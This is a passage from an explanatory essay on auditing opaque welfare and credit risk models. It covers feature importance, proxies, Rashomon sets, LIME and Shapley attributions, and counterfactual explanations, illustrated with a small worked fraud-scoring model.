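| Changed address (A) | 0.235 | 0% | 90% |
| Under 27 (Y) | 0.05 | 9% | 9% |

Late reporting and a changed address affect scores about equally, but their effects on decisions are very different. A person is flagged only if both are present. Giving everyone a new address completes the combination for the 90% who already report late, while making everyone late completes it only for the 10% who moved. The address has a larger overall effect because late reporting is more common than moving, but it isn't nine times as important in any one case, since each flagged person needed both.

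Being under 27 raises every score by 0.05 but changes no decision at the current threshold of 0.40. If the office lost staff and raised the threshold to 0.58, the model would flag only people under 27 who had both reported late and moved. It would then flag 9% of people if everyone's age were set to under 27, and nobody if everyone's age were set to 27 or over. Testing only scores may lead an auditor to worry about an input that never affects anyone, while testing decisions at a single threshold may miss an input that starts to matter when the budget changes. Braun and colleagues tried several thresholds and got similar results.

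### Correlated inputs and impossible people

All these tools can give misleading results when inputs are correlated, because changing one input alone produces people unlike any in the data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of shuffling pregnancy in a model that also includes gender, which creates pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives another example, retired children. The set-everyone test has the same problem if the auditor changes everyone to a man but leaves a pregnancy field unchanged. The model wasn't trained on such people, so its scores for them depend mostly on how that type of model extrapolates.

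Hooker and Mentch tested how correlation between inputs affects permutation importance by generating outcomes from a known formula with ten inputs, five of them equally weighted. When the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above an input whose true weight was 20% larger. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that, for a linear model, the measured importance of an irrelevant input correlated with a relevant one does not fall to zero, however many test cases are used.

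Correlation can also make an important factor look minor. For a weighted sum fitted by least squares, Hooker and Mentch show that the expected increase in squared error from shuffling an input is, per case,

2 × weight² × variance of the input

In the earlier example, late reports and missed appointments nearly always go together. The three models give lateness weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, so its importance in them is in the proportions 16 to 4 to 36. Splitting the weight evenly between the two inputs cuts the importance of lateness to a quarter, although the scores barely change.

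One remedy is to refit the model without the input and see how much accuracy falls. Another is conditional shuffling, which swaps values only among people who are otherwise alike. Hooker and Mentch found that these methods agreed, but they all gave correlated inputs less importance than their weights would suggest. If the developer drops either lateness or missed appointments, the other takes its place and accuracy hardly falls, so a reader might conclude that neither matters. On records of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after refitting, presumably because other inputs carried much of the same information.

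Refitting also compares two models, as Fisher and colleagues point out, so it doesn't measure how much either one relies on the input. This is a drawback for an audit, because the original model scored the people the office investigated. Conditional shuffling does test the original, but with dozens of inputs, few people are alike enough to swap values. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that ordinary and conditional measures often give drastically different results and that both have serious shortcomings. For a model in use, a sensible first step is to shuffle related inputs as a group, so that each person gets both the lateness and the missed appointments of one other person. This measures the pair's joint importance without creating people who report late but never miss an appointment. It can still create odd combinations with the remaining inputs.

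### Inputs that stand in for an omitted trait

Leaving ethnicity out of a model doesn't stop the model from responding to it, because other inputs may be proxies for it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) observes that a single input, such as a name on a CV, or a combination of inputs, such as a browsing history, can reveal a protected trait. A test that sets everyone's ethnicity to the same value can't detect this, because the model has no ethnicity column to change.

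Testing inputs one at a time is a start. Lenders often look for inputs that are highly correlated with a trait, but a correlation averages over everyone. A benefit code that only a few refugees have would reveal nothing about most people, and the refugee status of everyone who has it. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, who works for the lender Upstart, proposes looking for the most revealing value or range of values instead. The test calls an input a proxy if, somewhere in its range, the share of people who belong to the group reaches

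T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is how many times as likely group members are as others to have those values. With B set at 10, T is about 91% for a group that makes up half the population and about 24% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed cut-off of 95% would correspond to B = 19 for the large group and about 614 for the small one, so proxies for small minorities would usually pass. The test's weakness is that the organisation chooses B itself and could set it high enough for almost anything to pass.

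To find combinations of inputs that reveal an omitted trait, the auditor trains a second model to predict the trait from all the inputs together, then tests it on people it was not trained on. An AUC of 0.5 means this model predicts the trait no better than chance, while an AUC near 1 means the inputs reveal it almost as well as asking people directly would. The auditor can then remove groups of inputs and refit the model to see which ones carry the information.

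Even then, the risk model might not use that information. To check, the auditor can compare the shares flagged in each ethnic group, shuffle the suspected proxies together, and compare the shares again. If the gap shrinks a lot, those inputs were producing much of it. This test doesn't settle whether the office should keep them. Fisher and colleagues note that earlier misdemeanour convictions can reasonably predict reoffending but can also be a proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between groups.

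These tests need data on the trait itself for at least a sample of people. DWP, for example, had too few answers about race. Some lenders instead estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that such estimates can hide real disparities or create false ones, so a test that uses them and finds no disparity is only weak evidence that none exists.

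### Equally accurate models that rely on different inputs

The three lateness models illustrate a wider problem. Permutation importance describes one model, and another model with the same accuracy may rely on quite different inputs. Fisher and colleagues therefore measure reliance across the whole Rashomon set of nearly equally accurate models. Model class reliance is the range

[lowest reliance, highest reliance] among all models f with error(f) ≤ error(reference) + ε

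where the reference is a good model chosen in advance and ε is the extra error that the analyst accepts. If the highest value is near 1, no good model in the class needs the input and the office can drop it at little cost. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model relies on it. A wide range means that the developer's choice of model, and not the data, settled how much the input counts.

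Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS. They could not shuffle its inputs because its formula is secret, so they fitted models that imitated its violence scores for 3,373 of the Broward County defendants. They accepted imitations with up to about 10% more error than the reference. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, number of earlier offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. They concluded that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score, and possibly none.

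This conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one good imitation relies on race and sex, or on unrecorded proxies for them, as much as COMPAS does. Nobody outside the company can check this assumption. The result also doesn't show that COMPAS treats Black and white defendants alike, since the number of earlier offences can carry information about race.

A single model can mislead about which inputs matter, much more on some datasets than on others. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked inputs by their importance in the single best small tree and compared that ranking with one from 10,000 nearly optimal trees. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The agreement was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset, 0.02 on the anneal dataset and −0.22 on the bank dataset. Using the best 100 trees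 instead of one raised it to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64. This comparison is easier for trees because programs can list the nearly optimal ones. Fisher and colleagues left the calculation for neural networks as an open problem, and *CASHomon Sets* (2026) has since extended the search to several types of model at once.

For someone who has already faced an investigation, the relevant measure is how much the model in use relies on an input. The range of reliance across good models helps in judging the office's choice of model. If the office's model relies heavily on language skills and an equally accurate one would not, the office can't defend the input by saying that accuracy required it.

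### Reliance and causation

High reliance on late reporting means that changing this input changes the model's output or accuracy, not that late reporting causes fraud. People with irregular work may report late and also make more mistakes on their claims, so the input could improve the model's predictions even if lateness didn't cause the mistakes. In that case, sending everyone reminders might make reports punctual without reducing the number of wrong claims.

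Fisher and colleagues work out when reliance does have a causal meaning. Let T be a yes/no input, such as whether someone received a treatment, and Y the outcome. The model must predict the true average of Y for every combination of inputs. Among people with the same other inputs, who has T = 1 must be unrelated to how they would fare with or without it, and both values of T must be possible. Under squared error, reliance is then

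1 + [variance of T / average unexplained variance of Y] × Σ_t [(average effect of T)² + variance of the effect]

The sum adds the figures for people with T = 0 and people with T = 1, and the variance of the effect measures how much the effect differs between kinds of people. Even in this ideal case, reliance depends on more than the size of the effect. If everyone received the treatment, the variance of T would be 0 and reliance would be 1, however well the treatment worked. A fraud model fitted to past investigations is unlikely to meet the conditions, because officials chose whom to investigate. Studying many models does not help if they all omit the same unrecorded cause, a problem that *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) tries to account for.

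Changing one input in a table can also affect the score differently from making the same change in a person's life. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence shows only an input's direct effect on the score, with all other inputs held fixed. Someone who moves house may also have a new rent and a new neighbourhood, which may change the score too. To predict the total change in the score, an analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram of which facts influence which others.

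The results can depend heavily on that graph. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, built artificial credit data with a direct penalty for one gender. They measured the share of decisions that would change if gender acted only through routes the lender had declared unacceptable. The share was 43.0% with the correct graph. It fell to 1.2% when they omitted the direct link between gender and the outcome, so the test missed the discrimination they had built into the data.

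## Dividing one person's score among the inputs

Measures of overall importance describe how a model behaves across many cases, but a person under investigation wants to know what counted in their own case. An attribution method gives each input a number, its share of that person's score. The two best-known methods, LIME and Shapley values, work on any model that an auditor can run. Their numbers look precise but depend on choices that the person rarely sees, above all the choice of whom to compare that person with.

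### Fitting a simple model near one case

A model may be too complicated to summarise with a few weights and still behave simply for people who resemble one particular claimant. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed, relies on this. The program makes variants of the claimant's record by switching some inputs off, scores each variant with the model, and gives more weight to variants that are closer to the original. It then fits a short weighted sum to those scores and presents the weights as the explanation. Formally, it picks the simple model g that minimises

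error(f, g, π) + complexity(g)

Here f is the original model and π is the closeness weighting. The error is the squared difference between the two models' scores on the variants, weighted by π. The second term keeps g short, such as by limiting how many inputs it can use.

The small welfare model shows how much the weighting matters. Its formula is 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10A + 0.05Y + 0.15LA, for late reporting (L), a changed address (A) and being under 27 (Y), so someone with all three scores 0.60. Switching the three inputs on and off gives eight variants. If LIME counts almost only the variants that differ from this person's case in a single input, late reporting gets a weight of 0.35, because switching it off lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.25. If LIME counts all eight variants equally, late reporting gets 0.275, because half of them have no changed address and so lack the joint term. The weight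 on the address falls from 0.25 to 0.175 for the same reason, and nothing about the model or the person makes one setting correct.

LIME is good at exposing gross faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of new posts correctly. LIME's explanation of a single prediction made obvious a flaw in the data that this high accuracy had hidden. It attributed the prediction to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

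LIME is less dependable for finer questions. It usually samples its variants at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this as one of the sources of uncertainty. And if a model is highly nonlinear even for inputs close to the person's, no weighted sum will describe it well there. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the variants. Anyone who relies on a LIME explanation should ask for that measurement.

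### Shapley values and their axioms

Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a group's winnings among its members when what each one adds depends on who has already joined. For a risk score, the inputs are the members. Start with nothing known about the person and reveal their inputs one at a time. Each one moves the expected score up or down, and its Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed:

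φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of inputs. S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out input i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Only this division meets all four of the following conditions. The inputs' values add up to the difference between the person's score and the starting score. Two inputs that always have the same effect get the same value. An input that never has an effect gets zero. If a model is the sum of two others, each input's value is the sum of its values in those two models.

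*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) reaches the same formula from a different list of requirements. One of them is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that an input has a larger effect, that input's contribution must not fall. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes an older method for trees that fails this test. Suppose one tree puts a patient's risk at 80 if they have both a fever and a cough, and at 0 otherwise. A second tree gives the same scores but adds 10 for any cough. The older method credits each input with the change in average risk when the tree splits on that input. For a patient with both symptoms, it credits the cough with 40 in the first tree but only 25 in the second, where the cough matters more, because the second tree splits on the cough first.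 The cough's Shapley value rises from 30 in the first tree to 35 in the second.

Lundberg and Lee's SHAP applies Shapley values to models. It defines v(S) as the model's average score when only the inputs in S are known. Most models can't score a record with blanks, so the program usually fills in the unknown inputs with values from other people, called the background population, and averages the resulting scores. Once v is settled, the axioms determine how to divide the score among the inputs, but they don't specify who belongs in the background population.

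### One person, three comparisons

We can compare the same person, with L = A = Y = 1, first with someone who has none of the three traits, and then with a population in which 90% report late, 10% changed address and half are under 27, all independently. Being under 27 adds the same amount no matter when it is revealed, so only the order of the other two traits matters.

| Inputs revealed | Expected score, compared with someone who has none | Expected score, compared with the population |
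|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.3285 |
| Late | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Address | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Late and address | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the first comparison, late reporting adds 0.20 if it comes before the address and 0.35 if it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so late reporting's value is the average, 0.275. The address adds 0.10 or 0.25, for an average of 0.175, and being under 27 adds 0.05. The three values sum to 0.50, the difference between 0.10 and 0.60.

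In the second comparison, nearly everyone reports late, so learning that this person did changes the score little. It adds 0.0215 if learned before the changed address and 0.035 if learned after it, or about 0.028 on average. A changed address is rare, so it adds more, 0.2115 if learned before the late reporting and 0.225 if learned after it, or about 0.218 on average. Being under 27 adds 0.025.

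A third comparison uses everyone the model flags as the background. It is at least as natural for someone who asks why they rank so high among the people under investigation. All of the flagged people reported late and changed address, so neither input separates this person from the rest.

| Compared with | Starting score | Late | Address | Under 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who has none of the three | 0.10 | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.05 |
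| The whole population | 0.3285 | 0.028 | 0.218 | 0.025 |
| People the model flags | 0.575 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |

The main reason for the same score is late reporting in the first row, the address in the second and the person's age in the third. None of the three rows contains an error. They are answers to different questions, and a reader can't tell which question was answered if the explanation omits the comparison. An office can also choose which of these explanations to give. Kareem and Çeliktaş warn that because SHAP and LIME assume no causal structure, an organisation can pick, after the fact, whichever explanation makes its model look least biased. An office can largely prevent this by publishing its method and background population before it scores anyone.

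The office must also choose which output to divide. At the threshold of 0.40, the model flags 9% of the population. If the office divides this person's flag instead of their score, it has to account for the rise from 0.09 to 1. The changed address gets 0.855, late reporting gets 0.055 and being under 27 gets nothing, because age never changes a decision at that threshold. A person challenging an investigation probably cares more about the flag, but much of the standard software divides the score or its log-odds.

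Finally, Shapley's rule splits the joint term equally between late reporting and the address, so neither input's value shows how much of it comes from the joint term. Lundberg and colleagues offer interaction values that give the joint term separately. This term is 0.15 in the first comparison and 0.0135 in the second, so it too depends on the background.

### Why tree models are quick to explain

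Each added input doubles the time needed to go through every set of inputs. Three inputs have 8 subsets, and 100 inputs have about 10³⁰. For some models, Shapley values can be calculated more quickly. Lundberg and Lee show that in a weighted sum with independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average value. In an additive model without joint terms, the Shapley value is the height of the person's point on the input's chart minus the average height, so a reader can already see it on the chart.

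TreeSHAP is the shortcut for tree ensembles, the kind of opaque model that offices commonly use for tabular data. It works because a tree ten questions deep tests at most ten of the hundred inputs on the way to any endpoint, so the rest don't affect whether a case arrives there. The program goes through each tree once. When a question is about a revealed input, it follows the person's answer; otherwise, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each. It also counts how many sets of each size lead to each endpoint, because Shapley's formula weights sets by their size. It then adds up the results for all the trees, as the condition about sums of models allows.

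With T trees, L endpoints per tree, depth D and M inputs, the number of steps grows as T × L × D² instead of T × L × 2^M. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs, that is roughly 10⁸ instead of 10³⁶. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction of such a model in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) describes a faster algorithm for the same task.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes the results as exact, and they are exact for the stated way of filling in unrevealed inputs. Weighting branches by training cases is a choice to compare the person with the people in the training data. If a benefits office trained its model on past investigations, those are people whom officials had already found suspicious, not claimants in general.

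An auditor can use KernelSHAP on a neural network or a model behind a query interface. Lundberg and Lee prove that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if the closeness weights take one particular form. KernelSHAP runs the regression with those weights on a sample of the possible sets of inputs, so the result is an estimate whose quality depends on the sample size.

### Filling in correlated inputs

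When inputs are correlated, there are two defensible ways to fill in the unrevealed ones. The marginal version draws their values from the whole background population. The conditional version draws them only from people who match the person on the inputs already revealed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent.

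Take the three earlier models that put different weights on late reports and missed appointments. Suppose that half of recipients do both and the other half do neither. All three models then give everyone the same scores. For a person who did both, the values for lateness and missed appointments are:

| Weights in the model | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0 | 0.20 and 0 | 0.10 and 0.10 |
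| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.10 |
| 0.6 and −0.2 | 0.30 and −0.10 | 0.10 and 0.10 |

The marginal values follow each formula, but calculating them requires scoring hypothetical people who report late but never miss an appointment, and no such people exist. The conditional values avoid this problem, but in the first row they give credit to missed appointments, which that model ignores. Marginal values are therefore the better choice for an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses an input, while conditional values suit someone who wants to know what the facts about a person reveal about their likely score.

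Even a faithful attribution can mislead a reader who takes it as evidence about fraud. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that Shapley values, SHAP and LIME all give weight to suppressors, which are inputs that have no statistical link to the outcome but help the model by correcting another input. Suppose a model counts how many days late a report was and subtracts the days lost in the post. Postal delays have nothing to do with fraud, but these methods give them a contribution because the model uses them. This describes the model correctly, but a claimant could easily misread it as an accusation about their post.

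### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use these tools. Twenty-one had often found that two methods explained the same prediction differently. They were concerned when the methods disagreed about the top inputs, their order or the direction of their effect, as when one method counted a bankruptcy towards a loan refusal and another counted it against refusal. They didn't mind if only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales.

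Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly. One test used a neural network that predicts from seven inputs whether COMPAS would rate a defendant high-risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for more than one defendant. Sampling error can't be the main explanation, because KernelSHAP could go through all 128 sets of the seven inputs, and the team increased LIME's sample until its results settled. Disagreement was stronger on German credit data with 20 inputs, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

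Some of this disagreement is expected, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to this person's record, while a Shapley value measures their distance from other people. In a risk model where age matters a lot up to 30 and not at all afterwards, a 45-year-old has a gradient of zero for age but may still have a large negative Shapley value. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two methods is correct, because the methods satisfy different axioms and the user has to decide which axioms matter.

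Practitioners mostly don't decide that way. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, some of them academics, pairs of conflicting explanations. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it appeared, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition. Asked about their own work, 14 participants said they had met such conflicts. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and two tried to measure which explanation fitted the model better. These numbers are small, but the reliance on intuition is a particular worry for audits, because an auditor who keeps the explanation that looks sensible will tend to discard the one that reveals a fault.

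### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even if everyone agreed to use SHAP, its attributions might not show how a model behaves near one person, for example whether a slightly higher value of an input would raise or lower the score. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that an auditor who tries to infer this from any complete and linear method may do no better than guessing. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the score and the background average. It is linear if an input's contribution to a sum of models is the sum of its contributions to each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, are both complete and linear.

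We can see why from a model with just one input, the number of days a report was late. In this example, the background has equal numbers of people who were 0, 20, 30 and 40 days late.

| Days late | Score in the first model | Score in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Both models average 0.40, and both give someone who is 30 days late a score of 0.50, so by completeness, lateness contributes 0.10 in both. But another ten days would raise the score to 0.70 in one model and lower it to 0.30 in the other. Because the attribution is the same in both, no rule for interpreting it can determine whether further lateness would raise or lower the score.

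The proof assumes that inputs can vary continuously and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain one that changes direction near the person and compensates elsewhere. Neural networks are easily rich enough. Linear models aren't, because in a weighted sum you can work out the sign of a weight from the sign of the input's contribution and whether the person is above or below average on that input. The theorem also doesn't cover the small welfare model, because its inputs are yes/no and its formula is published. A developer who requires that the score never fall as lateness increases would also rule out the second model in the table.

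The theorem is about the worst case. It doesn't show that attributions for a typical fraud model are no better than guesses, or how often real models zigzag in this way. But an auditor who has only the attribution can't tell whether the model zigzags. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the example, one extra run with 40 days instead of 30 is enough to answer the question.

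*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a similar result using very simple functions and one group of correlated inputs instead, and proposes giving credit to whole groups. For the person in the welfare model, "late and moved" would get 0.45 and being under 27 would get 0.05, compared with someone who has none of the three, without any need to split the joint term. Compared with the whole population, though, the same group would get only about 0.247, so grouped scores still depend on the background.

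### Irrelevant inputs with high values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, criticize Shapley values using a logical definition of relevance. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee the prediction when fixed at the person's values, and irrelevant otherwise. They found cases in which Shapley values rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for functions with any number of yes/no inputs.

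The clearest example, from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), has two yes/no inputs. If the first is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output.

The Shapley values are calculated by averaging over all four combinations. The expected output is 0.75 with nothing revealed, 1 with the first input, 1.25 with the second and 1 with both. The first input adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0. The second adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The second input therefore gets all the credit, even though the first settles the output and the second makes no difference to it.

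SHAP is designed to divide the distance between a person's score and an average, here 0.25, among the inputs, not to find sufficient inputs. The first input gets a zero because its effects on that distance cancel out. The zero is correct in that sense, but someone who reads it as "played no part" will be wrong.

In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the critics trace the failures to the function v, the average score given the known inputs, rather than to Shapley's formula, and they propose a replacement for v. Létoffé and colleagues describe how to calculate such "corrected SHAP scores", which use the logical test instead of an average. In the simplest version, v(S) is 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the output, and 0 if it doesn't. The first input in their example then gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0.

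For the flag in the welfare model, this version gives 0.5 each to late reporting and the changed address, and 0 to being under 27, whatever share of the population reports late. That is probably closer to what a claimant means by a reason. But this version treats every combination of inputs as possible, however rare, and ignores the size of a change that doesn't alter the decision. It can also be slow to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that for one broad class of logical circuits, no score that respects relevance is likely to have a fast exact algorithm.

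### Attributions after retraining

A claimant's main reason can change when an office retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete all at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, which is unrelated to completeness in Bilodeau's theorem. The proof follows from the Rashomon effect, in which equally good models can put two correlated inputs in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model therefore has to reverse those inputs when one model replaces the other.

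Boosted trees make the imbalance worse, because whichever input the first tree picks absorbs the signal that the two share, leaving little for later trees to find in the other. In the idealised case that Caraker and colleagues analyse, the first input gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the second, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about five times the importance, though the two inputs are equally informative. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Neural networks have the same problem. *Signal or noise?* reports on networks that read electrocardiograms, all of which performed well and differed only in their random starting point. The average correlation between their attributions was only 0.52.

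Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP correctly computes the values for each model. They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging each input's importance across them, and reporting a tie where the data don't show which of two inputs matters more. In their tests, this kept reversals below 1%. The average is a sound basis for general statements about what predicts fraud in an office's records, but only one model scored any given claimant, and the average partly describes the 24 others. An office could avoid this mismatch by giving each person the average of all 25 models' scores. Because Shapley values are linear, averaging the person's 25 sets of contributions then gives the exact attribution for that score.

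### What an attribution can support

If an input's exact marginal Shapley value isn't zero, the model uses that input, because every term in the formula would be zero if changing the input never affected the score. Attributions can therefore reveal uses of an input that other tests miss. Shuffling surnames barely changed the accuracy of the invented model that adds 0.05 for a surname beginning with a vowel. But if 40% of people have such surnames, the surname's Shapley value for each of them is 0.03, which exposes the unfair treatment. A value of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the input, as Létoffé and colleagues' example shows, so an auditor who wants to rule out the use of an input should examine many people's values and then vary the input directly.

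A defensible statement about one person's score names the model, the output and the comparison. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report such assumptions. An office using the welfare model could write that this person scored 0.60, that the average for all recipients was 0.33, and that the changed address accounts for 0.22 of the 0.27 difference under Shapley's rule with marginal values. It couldn't add that moving house suggests fraud, because the attribution describes only the model.

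The person also couldn't learn from it what to do differently. If they had not changed address, their score would have fallen by 0.25, to 0.35. If they had reported on time, it would have fallen by 0.35, to 0.25. Either would have kept them below the threshold, but reporting on time would have lowered the score more, even though the comparison with all recipients gives the address nearly eight times as much credit.

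## Finding what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the decision. An attribution can't show this because it compares a score with an average, not with the decision threshold. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving these explanations to anyone who receives an automated decision. In their example, a lender tells a rejected applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. This doesn't require the applicant to understand the model or the lender to publish it. The EU's Court of Justice has since made similar remarks about telling people how a variation in their data would have changed the result.

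### Searching for the smallest change

When a developer trains a model, the program holds the past cases fixed and adjusts the weights. To find a counterfactual, it holds the weights fixed and adjusts one person's inputs. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered record x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real record, f is the model and y′ is a score that would change the decision. The first term penalises missing that score, and d measures the distance between x and the altered record x′. The program finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. It repeats the search from several random starting points, because a single search may stop at a record that is better than similar records but not the best overall. The different results can serve as alternative explanations.

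For a yes/no decision, a simpler definition is enough. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterfactual as the smallest change that flips the outcome. For a flagged record x, that means finding the record x′ that minimises d(x, x′) among all records that score at or below the threshold.

The choice of distance decides which of the many possible changes counts as the smallest. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance test score. They then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. One white student had a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. Using plain squared distance, the program proposed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. It treated one grade point as equal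 to one point on a test with a much wider range. Wachter and colleagues recommend this distance instead:

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of input k, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. Dividing each change by MAD_k makes it count for more when people vary little on that input. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones favours changing few inputs. With this distance, the same student needed a test score of 34.9 and no other change.

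*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that the scaling is still somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. A year in a job might count the same as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could explain similar refusals differently. A more sensible unit would be the money, time or effort that a change requires of the applicant, but lenders don't know this and it varies from one applicant to the next.

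### Two correct explanations for one flag

In the small welfare model, the person with all three traits scores 0.60, above the threshold of 0.40. Reporting on time would have lowered the score to 0.25, and not changing address would have lowered it to 0.35, so either alone would have prevented the flag. Being 27 or older would not have, because the score would still have been 0.55. Two correct explanations therefore each involve a single change, and someone has to choose which to send.

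The recommended distance doesn't settle the choice. In the population where 90% report late and 10% change address, the median absolute deviation of both inputs is zero, because most people have the same value for each. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) uses the standard deviation in such cases. It is 0.3 for both inputs, so both changes have the same distance, 1/0.3 or about 3.3. If only 5% of people had changed address, the distance for that input would rise to about 4.6 and late reporting would become the explanation, although neither the model nor the person had changed.

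The choice of explanation affects whether the person can catch a mistake. Suppose the office recorded the change of address in error. An explanation that mentions the address would let the person spot the error. One that mentions only late reporting would be equally true, but the person wouldn't learn from it that the address had counted.

An office may also have something to hide. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender, Bob, who tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work. Bob doesn't mention that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. He had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so Hinns and colleagues count this as cherry-picking, which they define as giving any explanation other than the one that ranks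 first under the provider's own criterion.

A provider can disguise this by choosing the criterion afterwards. In another of their examples, a woman of 30 has a temporary job and earns €25,000. One explanation changes her gender and raises her income to €28,000. Another makes her job permanent, her age 31 and her income €26,000. The first makes fewer changes, two rather than three. But the second is closer to her actual details on a standard scaled distance (1.025 against 1.044), so a lender that uses this measure can choose it and keep gender out of the letter. A provider can also choose between search programs, and *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows different programs producing conflicting counterfactuals for one credit applicant.

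Hinns and colleagues found that auditors can rarely detect cherry-picking, even with full access to the procedure, because ordinary variation between valid explanations often exceeds the effect of deliberate selection. They recommend fixed, reproducible procedures instead of relying on detection. An office could publish its distance measure and its rule for ties in advance, or send every explanation that needs only one change, which takes two sentences for the small model.

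Even a true counterfactual explanation can't show that a model doesn't discriminate. Wachter and colleagues note that if an explanation changes someone's race, the decision depended on race, but an explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race played no part. With the distance measure they recommend, the same model produced explanations that changed both race and test score for the two Black law students, but only test score for the three white students. Similarly, if the welfare office raised its threshold to 0.58, being 27 or older would also prevent the flag, but the office could truthfully cite late reporting without mentioning age.

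### Contesting a past decision

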